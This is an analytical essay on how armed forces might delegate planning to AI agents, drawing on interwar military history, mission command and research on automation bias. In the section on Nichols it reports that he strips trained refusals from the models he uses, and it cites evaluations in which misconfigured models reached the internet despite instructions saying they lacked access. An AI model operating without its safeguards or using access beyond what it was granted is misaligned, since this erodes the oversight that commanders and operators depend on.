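This habit predates the interwar period. The Modern War Institute's *What Is the US Military Preparing For?* describes how military leaders before 1914 kept their faith in massed attacks and high morale despite the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05.

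News from a war now travels much faster than it did between the world wars. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that German contractors send software updates straight to units in Ukraine, and that since July 2025 a Ukrainian programme has invited Western manufacturers to test equipment under fire. Ruzic argues that other countries could copy parts of this system, such as placing engineers with units, but not all of it. Ukrainians accept the risks because their country's survival is at stake, and no peacetime army could reproduce that willingness.

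Better reporting doesn't remove the old problem, though. Ruzic cites a Russian claim that the Lancet attack drone hit 77.7 per cent of its targets, and a force that reports its own hits has the same temptations as the bomber crews Butt checked. Griffin describes a study by Dima Adamsky that suggests a deeper difficulty, which is that an army can have all the evidence and still miss what it means. In the later Cold War the United States built new precision weapons, but Soviet theorists, whose country was least able to match them, were the first to recognise how far they changed war. Most of the evidence from Ukraine also concerns drones, so it is less useful for judging agents that plan for a brigade.

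### Where the carrier comparison works

Daniels has tested the comparison with aircraft carriers more carefully than most people who use it. He finds that it works in four respects:

- American planners had treated Japan as their main Pacific rival since about 1905, so the navy had a definite enemy and ocean to plan for.
- The navy ran realistic experiments and analysed the results.
- Moffett kept aviators inside the officer corps, where they could rise to command carriers and fleets.
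- The Americans were lucky, both in having Moffett and in the risks the Japanese took at Midway.

The advice to focus on a definite opponent has become harder to follow since Daniels wrote in 2023. He recommended China, but Ruzic notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy puts homeland defence and the Western Hemisphere ahead of it.

Some of Daniels's history also needs correcting. He says the Japanese navy failed to develop officers with aviation experience, but Yamamoto had commanded a carrier and run the navy's aviation department. Daniels contrasts the seven carriers Japan produced in 1942–43 with ninety American ones, but that gap owed at least as much to American shipbuilding capacity as to the navy's ideas.

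He lists three ways the comparison fails. AI has uses in every service, whereas the carrier belonged to one. The Pentagon's AI office sat at the policy level, while the services would have to build most of the applications. And companies and universities do the leading work, not the military. The Pentagon moved the AI office under its research arm in August 2025, which changed the second difference but didn't remove it, because the office still doesn't run a service. AI's breadth is the hardest difference to overcome, because Moffett could defend naval aviation as one thing with one purpose.

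### Radio in 1940

Herrman expects AI agents to do for planning what radio did for manoeuvre in 1940. He argues that the French relied on fixed defences and slow couriers, while the Germans had rewritten their doctrine and built a force around FM radio, so German tanks, infantry and aircraft could coordinate faster than the French could respond. Herrman co-founded a company that sells AI planning software, and he promotes its products in the article.

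His history is partly right. Many French light tanks had no radio, and neither did Gamelin's headquarters at Vincennes. But he is almost certainly wrong about FM, since German tank radios were AM and FM tank radios were a later, American development. Both armies could have had good radios, but the Germans gained more from theirs because they had already taught junior commanders to act on their own. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Daniels works, quotes the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall, who similarly held that technology makes a military revolution possible but that it happens only when people develop new ways of operating.

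Radio also moved authority upward. Ding and Dafoe (2021) report in *Engines of Power* that the US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers at sea saw it as a threat to their authority. Before radio, a captain out of sight of land made his own decisions. Radio helped panzer commanders use their initiative, but it helped officials ashore interfere with captains. A general could likewise use AI agents to let each brigade plan for itself, or to plan every brigade's battle centrally in the style of the methodical battle.

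The comparison with radio is weakest on what the machine contributes. Radio carried a person's decision from one place to another, whereas an agent would help make it. One of Herrman's examples shows the limits of speed. In January 2022, planners at an American corps headquarters needed an airfield in Poland for people leaving Ukraine. They spent most of a day gathering scattered information and then weeks sending people to inspect the sites. An agent could certainly have gathered the information faster. Herrman thinks it could also have saved the weeks of inspections by combining radar feeds, social media and logistics records, but those sources may not show whether a runway can take heavy transport aircraft.

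### AI as electricity

Ding and Dafoe think the usual comparisons are too narrow. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses and brings its full benefit only when people change other things around it. Ding and Dafoe note that a review of 60 cases of military innovation, drawn from 73 books and articles, doesn't mention electricity.

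Some scholars expect general-purpose technologies to affect armed forces broadly, slowly and partly through industry. Electricity ran searchlights, telephones, ships' guns and submarines. It also raised factory output, and by the end of the First World War Britain was building 30,000 aircraft a year. Nobody foresaw most of this. People expected electric death rays, and in the 1930s the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether one was possible. He suggested detecting aircraft by radio instead, which led to radar. Even Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer who patented well over a hundred devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

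Radio took decades to come into full military use. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried wireless telegraphs by 1900. Aircraft first carried radios in the First World War, but they worked badly, and the German air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938.

Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors. An owner who replaced a steam engine with one large motor but kept the belts and shafts saved very little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work. Electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. A headquarters that gives each section an agent but keeps the same sections, meetings and approvals resembles the factory with one large motor.

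Ding and Dafoe also argue that a force needs a civilian industry skilled in the new technology. Britain had one in 1914 but Russia did not, and one of the two Russian armies at the battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. To check that Russia wasn't simply behind in everything, they compare submarines, where the Russian navy was much closer to the British. The comparison is clever but imperfect, because Russia also depended on Germany for submarine engines. Ding and Dafoe call their study a first step and accept that one case can't settle much.

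By analogy with electricity, they suggest that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they acknowledge that technologies may now spread faster. That date looks too late for AI's spread, because the Pentagon could give its staff GenAI.mil without rewiring any buildings. Reorganizing work around AI could still take that long.

### What each comparison predicts for a headquarters

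| Question about the rules | If AI is like carriers | If AI is like electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes them? | One office with its own officers and budget | Each branch, for the jobs it already does |
| Where do they appear? | In a separate doctrine for agents | In the existing manuals on intelligence, supply and planning |
| Who needs training? | Specialists and the senior officers who command them | Every staff officer |
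| When do they settle? | Within about twenty years, or sooner after a defeat | Piece by piece over several decades |
| What limits do they set? | Much the same limits for all agents | Different limits for different tasks |

Posen's theory also predicts separate rules for separate sections, so finding them wouldn't prove that electricity is the better comparison. On Posen's account the rules differ because each section protects its own work, whereas on the electricity account they differ because the tasks need different checks. Summarising reports is much the same task in intelligence and in supply, so if the two sections end up with very different rules for it, the more likely explanation is that they are protecting their territory.

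For ordinary staff work, electricity looks like a better guide than the aircraft carrier, since people in every branch already use AI. The carrier is a better guide to something narrower, such as a drone force or a new kind of staff built around agents. Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like the internal combustion engine or electricity than like a weapon. Between the wars that engine drove tanks, aircraft and lorries, and armies wrote doctrine for each of those uses, not for the engine.

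### A test for a claimed lesson

Five questions help to decide whether an interwar lesson applies to AI:

1. How did the practice work, step by step?
2. Where did forces try it and get bad results?
3. Which job involving AI has the problem that the practice solved?
4. What is new that could undo the effect?
5. What evidence would show that the lesson doesn't apply?

One example is the advice to create a separate corps for AI, which would keep specialists by giving them their own route to high rank. The US Navy had trouble keeping its electricians, and Fiske complained in 1896 that most of the men who became proficient left for civilian jobs. He had proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, and a vice-president of General Electric raised one, about a thousand strong, for the war with Spain in 1898.

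Separate corps have a mixed record. The British Tank Corps kept its specialists but let them drift away from the other branches. In 1899 Congress took the opposite approach with the US Navy's engineers, merging their separate corps into the main body of naval officers on the principle that every officer now had to be an engineer to some degree. The Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers, which the British army created in 1942, did well as a separate corps and had 158,000 members by May 1945. It maintained and repaired equipment that other branches used.

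AI agents create some work that needs specialists and some that existing staff can mostly do. Testing agents, securing them and finding out why they failed take skills that companies pay well for but the army has been slow to reward with promotion. Planning a river crossing with an agent mostly takes knowledge of river crossings, which operations officers and engineers already have.

Conditions have also changed since the Tank Corps. People in every branch already have AI agents, so no corps could keep the planning to itself. Models change so often that knowledge of one version soon goes out of date, which makes a permanent group of testers more useful.

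The lesson therefore carries over to a small corps that tests and maintains agents, but not to one that does the planning. The small corps's officers would need to serve regularly in ordinary headquarters, as Moffett's served with the fleet. The judgment against a planning corps would be wrong if, over a series of wargames, brigades with specialist agent operators kept beating brigades whose ordinary planners used the same agents.

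## Delegation: what an agent may decide

A commander has to decide what AI agents may do without asking, no matter who tests and maintains them. Interwar armies had to decide the same thing about colonels, lieutenants and corporals. The German and French answers are useful to compare because the two armies had broadly similar weapons and expected to fight each other.

### Stated aims and central timing

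The German army issued its field manual, *Truppenführung* ("troop leadership"), in two parts in 1933 and 1934. It taught mission command, which let subordinates choose their methods, and officers learned that doing nothing was a worse fault than choosing the wrong means.

*German Tactical Doctrine* (1942), the Military Intelligence Service's summary of what American officers learned at the German staff college before the war, describes the limits on this freedom. A subordinate could change his mission only if events had made it impossible. He then had to choose a substitute that helped the overall plan, tell his superior at once and take full responsibility. A battalion commander who found the bridge destroyed could look for another crossing, but he could not give up an intact bridge because he preferred a different objective.

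In the French methodical battle, attackers paused after each planned step so that the artillery could move up. The infantry's speed set the pace, according to History of War's review of Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster*, a book on French doctrine. *A Policy of Defeat* (Campbell and McIntyre, 2018) describes units moving between lines on the map to a strict timetable, with long-range guns controlled by corps or higher headquarters. A battle at that speed could run on field telephones and couriers, and the army spent only 0.15 per cent of its 1923–39 budget on communications equipment.

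French generals also doubted their subordinates. In 1925, five of the eight senior corps commanders the army consulted thought reserve sergeants could not lead a combat group of about a dozen men. The planners of the Maginot Line, the fortified barrier on the German frontier, chose huge forts over scattered blockhouses partly because officers in a fort could keep their men in sight.

| Assumption about | *Truppenführung* | Methodical battle |
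|---|---|---|
| Subordinates | Common training lets them work out what the commander would want | Short-service conscripts and reservists need close direction |
| Communications | Orders may arrive late or not at all, so everyone must know the aim | Telephones and couriers are enough, because headquarters sets the pace |
| Risk | Waiting usually costs more than an imperfect decision | Attacking without coordination costs more than waiting |

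Historians disagree about whether the French army's 1936 *Instruction* on handling large formations gave subordinates more freedom. Campbell and McIntyre think it made the doctrine more restrictive. Passmore (2026), in *Au contact*, finds a shift towards initiative. The new text kept methodical preparation for attacks on solid fronts, but against a less established enemy it preferred "sudden and brutal action" to detailed preparation. Both views may be right, because Passmore studies small infantry groups, while Campbell and McIntyre mostly discuss artillery and high command. A French platoon could have gained some freedom while the guns it depended on stayed under tight control.

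*Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, describes how the Germans also disagreed among themselves, arguing in their military magazines between the wars about whether radio had removed the need for units to act independently. Some officers asked why a unit should guess what a general wanted if he could speak to every unit.

### What happened at Sedan

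Guderian's corps reached the Meuse at Sedan on 12 May 1940 and crossed the next afternoon. Friedrich Kirchner, who commanded the 1st Panzer Division, pushed several kilometres beyond the river. He kept going that night without orders because he knew Guderian wanted armoured units to advance as far as they could.

*Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) adds details that admirers of German initiative tend to leave out. The corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing before the campaign. Kirchner's division had a detailed schedule for its supporting fire, of the kind people associate with the French. The divisions on either side of him had stalled, so his advance left little more than an infantry brigade in a narrow salient with no tanks. When scouts saw French tanks gathering on 14 May, Guderian hurried back to the river and got his own tanks across. They narrowly beat the French to the high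 ground.

Guderian's coordination preserved the opportunity that Kirchner's initiative had created. The French lost a race for a ridge at Sedan, which is good evidence that delay did serious harm there, but the battle is much weaker evidence that commanders should delegate as much as possible.

The historian Marco Sigg, whose findings the Australian article summarises, found little use of mission command at the lower tactical levels of the German army but plenty among senior commanders, who used it to go well beyond their orders. On 17 May, for example, Guderian's superior told him to halt. Guderian asked to be relieved, was back in charge the same day, and resumed his advance, calling it a reconnaissance in force. Historians would probably call this insubordination if the French had cut him off.

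Opposite the Maginot Line, the German and French armies sometimes reversed roles. Passmore describes a German corps commander, Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, who complained that nobody could act independently because the high command had not shared its plans. Meanwhile, French infantry formed their own patrol groups, and one reserve officer wrote that platoon leaders did everything and sometimes imposed the orders on their superiors. Freedom to pursue an aim is as useless to an AI agent that hasn't been told the aim as it was to Geyr.

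Lythgoe's comparison of two Israeli campaigns is fairer in one way than a comparison of France and Germany, because both campaigns involved the same army and the same main enemy. In the Sinai in 1956, Israeli brigades operated almost independently, with mixed results and a lot of friendly fire. The army then gave more control to divisions and corps, and in 1967 it won decisively. Command can't explain all of that victory, since the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the first morning. Lythgoe concludes that a commander's stated intent loses its value as the situation changes, so commander and subordinate have to keep updating their shared understanding. An agent's authority could likewise expire after, say, six hours unless the commander renews it.

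### Nichols's case for commanding agents

Nichols, the Air Force cyber officer who runs agents in his basement, wants armed forces to treat agents as subordinates and stop treating them as tools. His argument has five steps:

1. An agent with tools, memory and the ability to plan can act on a commander's intent.
2. A commander can learn what an agent is good at from its record on particular tasks.
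3. A subordinate must be able to carry on when cut off, so units should control the models they depend on.
4. An agent cannot answer for what it does, so its commander owns all the authority and all the risk.
5. Armed forces should therefore organise agents under named commanders and qualify them on real missions.

The evidence for the first step is thin. His agents buy underpriced computer hardware, so he soon learns whether they did well, and a bad purchase costs him money. He also argues that agents count as subordinates, because the June memorandum requires autonomous systems to respect the chain of command and only something able to break a rule can do that. Yet he removes the refusals that companies train into the models he uses, and with them some of the discretion that is supposed to make agents subordinates. He would answer that he retests every altered model and that the military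 should have officials certify theirs, but neither practice restores the ability to refuse.

His second step is a good idea, but his example is awkward. The nonprofit METR measures how well AI models complete tasks of different lengths. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had completed. Commanders usually assume that a captain who can plan a river crossing can also read a timetable, but they would have to test an agent on both.

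The third step is reasonable, since jamming, a strike on a data centre or a contract dispute could cut a unit off from its model. But the German rule required a subordinate who changed his mission to report at once. An agent that has lost contact can't do that, and it would have the most freedom to act when nobody could correct it and its information might be out of date.

### Accountability, training and strange failures

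Nichols concedes that an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind, but argues that the responsibility it cannot bear falls on the commander who fielded it, so nobody can avoid responsibility by blaming a machine. He wants units to record model versions, orders, agents' tasks and human interventions, and to count how many further agents each agent creates.

Holding the commander responsible for an agent's decisions usefully settles whom to blame, but it does little to prevent mistakes. A German officer who changed his mission knew he would have to justify it, which gave him a reason to hesitate. An agent has no comparable reason, so the commander has to restrain it with hard limits. A commander could also end up responsible for thousands of decisions that no person saw. If superiors punish agents' errors but not delays, most commanders will delegate almost nothing.

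The lack of a shared training culture is harder to answer. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, from the US Army War College's press, lists high proficiency and a common ethos among the requirements of mission command. Prussia needed decades to build them. In 1858 its ruler ordered superiors to stop interfering too early, and in 1888 the army firmly established the principle in its manual, but officers were still arguing about it in the early 1900s. An agent can read every manual in an afternoon, and copies of one model are more alike than any two officers. But an agent hasn't spent years with a particular colonel learning what he means by "quickly", and an update may change how it interprets the word.

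Agents also fail in ways that officers would not expect. Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) refers to a growing body of research that finds dangerous behaviour by agents even in harmless settings. The article is about a company selling an alternative, but Nichols, who favours agents, gives a similar warning. He recounts three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents because a misconfiguration gave models internet access that their instructions said they lacked. A hidden flaw in a model also affects every copy, whereas one soldier's bad day does not spread to other soldiers.

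Nichols points out that a commander who finds a flaw in an agent can fix every copy at once. He proposes starting with about six officers, each running a unit of agents for a year with ten people, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. They would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force.

Some advocates of agents want them as fellow planners rather than subordinates. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, expect agents to join the planning group as active participants, with objectives that shift as the group learns. They insist that the human role remains decisive. But if agents help set the aim, the commander can't easily judge whether they have stayed within it.

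### Working out when to keep the review

Suppose an officer can check an agent's order before it goes out. The check catches some mistakes but takes time. With invented units of cost, the comparison is:

loss without review = agent's error rate × cost of an error

loss with review = error rate after review × cost of an error + cost of delay

Suppose the agent is wrong 4 per cent of the time, or 2 per cent after an officer's review, and the delay counts as a loss of 1.

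| Cost of an error | Agent acts alone | Officer reviews first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | 0.02 × 100 + 1 = 3 | Keep the review |
| 10 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 0.02 × 10 + 1 = 1.2 | Delegate |

Reviewing an order and delegating it are equally good choices when the harm from an error is 50. At the bridge, the harm might be 100 for sending the battalions to the wrong crossing and 10 for sending a drone to the wrong hill, so the commander should review the first order and delegate the second. Moving ammunition, which CSET has studied as a job for decision aids, probably falls in between, since a driver on the wrong road can often turn round. The law excludes some decisions, above all those on the use of force, from this calculation.

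If the loss from delay is 3 instead of 1, the loss from reviewing the expensive order is 5, and the agent should act alone. French and German officers disagreed about these quantities. The French expected subordinates to make many errors and waiting to cause little loss, while the Germans expected the reverse. At Sedan the French badly underestimated the loss from waiting.

Commanders rarely know any of the four numbers. To tell a 4 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one with the confidence researchers usually want, a staff would need about 1,100 cases at each rate, and it would have to start again if an update changed the model's behaviour. Few headquarters measure how many errors their reviewers catch. In the example where an error causes a loss of 100, a review is worthwhile only if it removes at least a quarter of the agent's errors. An officer who approves orders unread removes none,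 so the review raises the loss from 4 to 5, and the brigade would do better without it.

An error also does more harm when several units make it at once, because a brigade can usually rescue one misdirected battalion but not five. If five battalions each rely on an independent planner who is wrong 4 per cent of the time, the chance that all five are wrong at once is about one in ten million. If all five use the same model and the same faulty report, that chance could be as high as one in 25.

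How much delay hurts depends largely on the enemy, and sometimes delay helps. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command* argues that human commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace. Command systems built for speed can fall into cycles of action and reaction that escalate beyond human control, especially when both sides have them. In a crisis, an officer who holds up a message may therefore be the most useful part of the system.

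### What American commanders have handed over

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has used AI in combat in 2026. On 11 March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that AI tools were sifting data for operations over Iran and said humans always made the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the Maven software marks possible targets on live video and lets a user select one and compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, also moved to give Maven stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

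In June the Pentagon went further with Agent Network, the agent project in Hegseth's January strategy. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets. According to MeriTalk, the department calls them "human-supervised" and also wants them to support planning and predictive targeting.

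Formally, then, commanders have delegated the search but no decision to strike. The promised speed makes supervision harder. An officer who needs five minutes to check an option properly can check twelve in an hour, and agents that work in seconds can produce far more. Either most options wait, which wastes the speed, or officers check them less carefully.

In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence intelligence security official who did not work on Agent Network says that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was otherwise enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents. Nichols's rule that a commander owns every risk assumes that somebody has a list of the agents.

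The usual terms for human control do little to settle what an agent may decide. Breaking Defense (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves or vetoes each significant action, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in when necessary. It finds wide agreement that humans should be in control but little clarity about how. Agent Network puts a person in the loop for a strike, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether anyone reviews what the agents leave out.

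### China and central control

Nichols asserts that China's military is centralising and testing whether AI can replace commanders Xi Jinping no longer trusts. He gives no evidence that such a test is under way. The motive is plausible, since Xi has removed many senior officers since 2023. For years before that, Chinese military newspapers criticised officers who could not judge a situation or grasp a superior's intention. French generals held a similar view of their reservists between the wars.

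Public evidence shows interest in AI for command but not who would give up authority to it. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of what the Chinese military has asked suppliers for, lists decision aids for headquarters at several levels and for targeting at sea, in the air and in space. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) describes a system that its developers call an "AI brain plus tool army". A central language model interprets a request, plans the work and allocates computing power, and agents carry out the individual tasks. Although this resembles centralised command, it is a way of organising software, so an army that favoured mission command could use the same design.

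The Washington Times (2023) covered a study by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which found the Chinese military wary of using AI in combat if it could not control or trust it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* quoted one of the institute's analysts on Chinese reluctance to adopt generative AI without careful testing. These findings are three years old and come from the air force of a potential opponent of China, but they suggest that a force can distrust its officers and its machines at the same time.

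### Do agents get the freedom that people get?

The US military teaches mission command, but it doesn't give agents the same latitude as people, at least where lives are at stake. An American platoon leader can order soldiers to fire on an enemy position, but no agent in Agent Network has that authority. Even Nichols, who wants agents treated as subordinates, would keep them from lethal force. Yet staff who need several offices to agree before a paper can go forward may build their own agents for unclassified work. In both cases, the latitude an agent gets depends less on command philosophy than on how much harm a mistake would do.

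One objection is that this compares agents with the freedom American officers have in doctrine, not in practice. Lythgoe thinks many army commanders control too much because they distrust subordinates or dislike risk. We would expect the same commanders to limit agents tightly too. The two explanations lead to different predictions about low-risk work inside a brigade. If the risk of the task matters most, even a controlling colonel will let an agent redirect drones and reschedule trucks. If habits of command matter most, a colonel who insists on approving every patrol will insist on approving those decisions too, and agents will get real freedom only in brigades where lieutenants already have it.

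The Pentagon is developing Agent Network with three of its highest regional headquarters, those for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Four-star commanders may therefore be among the first to choose, as commanders once did with radio, whether to use agents to give their subordinates more freedom or to direct their battles for them.

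## Trust: how far people rely on machine advice

The officers who work with an agent will decide for themselves how much of its advice to take, whatever a four-star commander allows it to decide. Trust is a belief about how well a machine will perform, while reliance is behaviour, such as changing an answer because the machine disagrees or sending its draft without checking the map. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires watching people work, and the two often don't match.

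Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, gave officers there and at the Naval War College different descriptions of military AI, then asked them separately how far they trusted it and whether they supported using it. He found in October 2023 that when the AI made tactical decisions under a machine's supervision, officers supported using it more than they trusted it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept kinds of warfare they have doubts about. An officer in that position could rely on a system every day and still tell a researcher that he distrusts it.

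### What officers say they trust

A second survey at the same colleges that month tested which features of an AI system affect officers' trust. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine invented systems with randomly varied features. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. Trust averaged 0.68 when people kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Expected civilian deaths mattered most, and trust averaged 0.47 for the systems expected to kill the most civilians.

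Lushenko calls the officers sceptical, but most of these averages are a little above the midpoint, so "cautious" may be a better word. He also stresses that they want international regulation, although trust was almost the same under international rules (0.67) as under American ones (0.66).

The survey is weaker evidence about headquarters than the article's title implies. Officers read about a new technology that the army was using in a large war for jobs such as strikes, intelligence collection and relaying messages, but the scenario didn't include AI advising a general. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of the same survey, presents the results as being about trust in machines on the battlefield, which is closer to what he asked. He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, but he didn't test that.

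He then put the questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at ordinary universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission. That looks worrying, though it shows only the cadets' attitudes and not how they would behave.

### What people do with the advice

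*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) is the starting point for most research on reliance in military settings. It reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times with feedback, and then judged ten partly hidden aircraft in seven or ten seconds each. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

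People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a middling amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The evidence for the rise looks stronger than the evidence for the fall, because three-quarters of the responses came from people who scored below about a third on the background scale, leaving few experts at the top. A person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one is using the aid properly, so switching isn't a mistake in itself.

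People who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer on the AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for people who had got them all right. It makes sense for people to rely on advice where they are weak, but that is also where they are least able to notice bad advice. At the bridge, the engineer would probably argue with the agent about the river but accept its fuel estimate without reading it.

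*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the first experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Score for trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
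| Switched after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than the public but relied on it much less. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with about 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. They think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it.

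The public and the cadets may have differed for other reasons. The public sample did barely better than chance during practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should account for some of this, but perhaps not all. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing doesn't depend on knowing about AI. That is true, but deciding whether to believe the machine may depend on it.

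Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That adviser was no more accurate than the other, because chance decided when either was right. Kahn and colleagues take the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding to a label. That is reasonable if an army's labels are honest, but it means that officially approving an untested agent could do a lot of harm.

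### Two errors in the same force

The count behind the last row of the table is doubtful, so the row may exaggerate how much more often cadets rejected good advice than accepted bad advice. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only the 516 rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and an AI gave the advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 520 easier rounds with AI advice. The 516 therefore seem to include almost all of these, and in many of them the cadet must already have agreed with the AI. If so, many of the cadets counted as rejecting good advice were right the first time and had no reason to switch.

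Two of the American accidents that Ding studied are better evidence that one force can trust machines both too little and too much. Before the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under extreme stress reported that it was diving. Kahn and colleagues count this as people rejecting a machine that was right. The Patriot accidents of 2003, which killed three people, had several causes. According to Horowitz and Kahn, one was a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

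Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, because every participant received advice to accept or reject. An officer whose agent leaves out the upstream crossing without notice receives no advice about it to evaluate.

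### Fifty errors in a thousand

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 95 per cent of them are right, leaving 50 errors. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 10 through, while hurried reviewers who catch 30 per cent let 35 through, even though the aid is equally accurate in both cases.

| How often the aid is right | Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors made | Errors that get through |
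|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 95% | 30% | 50 | 35 |
| 98% | 30% | 20 | 14 |
| 99% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

If a staff replaces an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time with one that is right 98 per cent of the time, but then checks its advice less carefully, it can end up with more errors than before. An aid that is right 99 per cent of the time but has no reviewers only matches the 95 per cent aid with good reviewers.

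People do relax when an aid is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A short run of correct answers is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time will get forty messages in a row right about one time in eight, so the duty officer who stopped reading after forty correct messages could easily have been using one.

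The careful reviewers may also reject good recommendations. If they reject one in twenty of these, they lose about 48 good recommendations to stop 40 bad ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

None of this helps a commander who doesn't know what share of the machine's errors reviewers catch. Approval records don't show this, because a recommendation approved unread looks the same in them as one approved after careful review. A staff can measure the share by planting known errors among the real recommendations and counting how many the reviewers find.

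### Pilots and their instruments

The instrument panel was probably the interwar machine that most tested people's trust. A pilot in cloud can't see the horizon, and the balance organs in his inner ear may tell him that he is turning when his wings are level. Experienced airmen in the 1920s believed that good instincts would keep them straight. Some noticed that their compasses began to rotate whenever they entered cloud, and decided that clouds must contain magnetic fields. In *Trust and Tech*, Chapa (2021), an Air Force pilot with a doctorate in philosophy, draws on the historian Timothy Schultz for this account and uses it to argue for AI education.

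In 1929 Jimmy Doolittle, an army lieutenant, flew a complete flight, including the landing, under a hood that hid everything except his instruments. By 1932 American commercial pilots had to pass an instrument test to get a licence. The Army Air Corps had the same technology but made much less use of it. When a student asked about the instruments in the autumn of 1941, his instructor told him they were for airline pilots. An American bomber pilot in England later wrote to a trainee, urging him to get all the instrument flying he could because it was the difference between life and death. Joe Duckworth, a colonel who had flown thousands of hours as a civilian, rebuilt the Army's instrument training, and by 1943 every student in basic flying school had to pass an instrument check.

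Chapa says the Air Corps lacked the institutional will. That may be slightly harsh, since the Air Corps did improve its equipment and training after about a dozen airmen died flying the mail in 1934, many of them in winter weather. But peacetime flying seldom required such improvements, because an army pilot could usually wait for the sky to clear.

Good instrument training also covered how the instruments fail. An aircraft measures its speed through a tube that faces the airflow. If ice blocks the tube, the reading can change with height instead of speed. A pilot who knows this can trust the dial over his own senses and still recognise when it is wrong. Officers have no similar short list of failures for a language model, whose mistakes usually look as fluent as its correct answers.

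The other interwar cases fit the idea that people develop well-founded trust by practising under difficult conditions, and that their trust becomes unreliable without feedback. British fighter pilots learned to rely on controllers in repeated trials against bombers that were allowed to turn. American airmen trusted the Norden bombsight because of tests in fair weather, and British bomber crews believed their own reports until Butt checked them against photographs.

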